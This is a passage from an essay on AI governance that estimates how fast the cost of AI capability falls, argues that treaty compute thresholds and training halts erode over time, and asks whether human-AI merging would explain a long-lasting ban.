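The threefold figure is an assumption, but there is evidence to replace it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability threefold a year. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every two years, or grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Their examples of particular systems show a slightly slower fall.

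| Basis for the estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Time from $1 billion to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed rate | 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Matching the language model GPT-3, 2020–2022 | 3.2 times | 4.0 years |
| Training an image classifier, 2017–2021 | 3.8 times | 3.5 years |
| Algorithms and hardware combined | 4.2 times | 3.2 years |

These figures come from before AI did much AI research, so the present rate could well be faster. Researchers merged with AI could speed progress up further. If they doubled the pace in both algorithms and hardware, the 3.2 years would become 1.6.

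The treaty's own thresholds would become less effective in the same way. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, a system that needed 10^24 FLOP to train when governments signed the treaty would need only 10^22 after 4.2 years, and a developer could then train it without approval. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to ban research into better algorithms, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Without the ban, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

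Many developers won't need to train a system, because they can download one. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that even an AGI that was expensive to develop could be cheap to copy. DeepSeek and some other leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the six-month gap between American and Chinese companies is roughly how far open-weight models trail the best private ones. Once a company has published a dangerous model, inspectors can't recall it. A limit would therefore have to stop developers from training such models, or at least from releasing them, and it would have to take effect within months of the first company showing what was possible.

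Pilz and colleagues see some hope in the performance effect. The largest companies will probably discover dangerous capabilities first, so governments can deal with the worst risks by overseeing a few companies, at least for a time. Those companies could also use their better models to build defenses before weaker developers catch up.

A halt would remove part of that advantage. Pilz and colleagues explain that when leaders reach a ceiling on performance, others catch up as costs fall. A legal limit on training would set such a ceiling for everyone who obeys it. If some research continued despite the ban, illegal developers would get closer to the best legal systems every year and could then pass them. The longer a halt lasted, the more it would depend on catching small projects.

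### Whether a working ban would owe its success to merging

Suppose that by 2045 a ban on dangerous AI has held for fifteen years, and that some of the officials who run it have merged with AI. Governments could have counted chips, posted inspectors and imposed sanctions without merged humans. The political leaders who agreed to start the ban wouldn't have needed implants to do so either.

The order of events is also a reason not to credit merging with a halt to AI development. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the halt must come before augmentation, people with ordinary brains have to bring it about. *If Anyone Builds It* says that people who disagree about augmentation can still cooperate on a halt, so its supporters wouldn't need to believe in merging.

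Merged humans could do more to keep a ban going. After fifteen years of falling hardware prices, inspectors might have to find clusters a small fraction of the size that mattered at the start, and better-designed chips could make such clusters detectable. Productive merged systems might also reduce the temptation to leave the agreement, as in the two-player game, provided the treaty allowed them and inspectors could tell them apart from unmerged systems. Merging might then explain why the ban lasted fifteen years instead of five, but the ban would have had to exist first to give merging time to develop.
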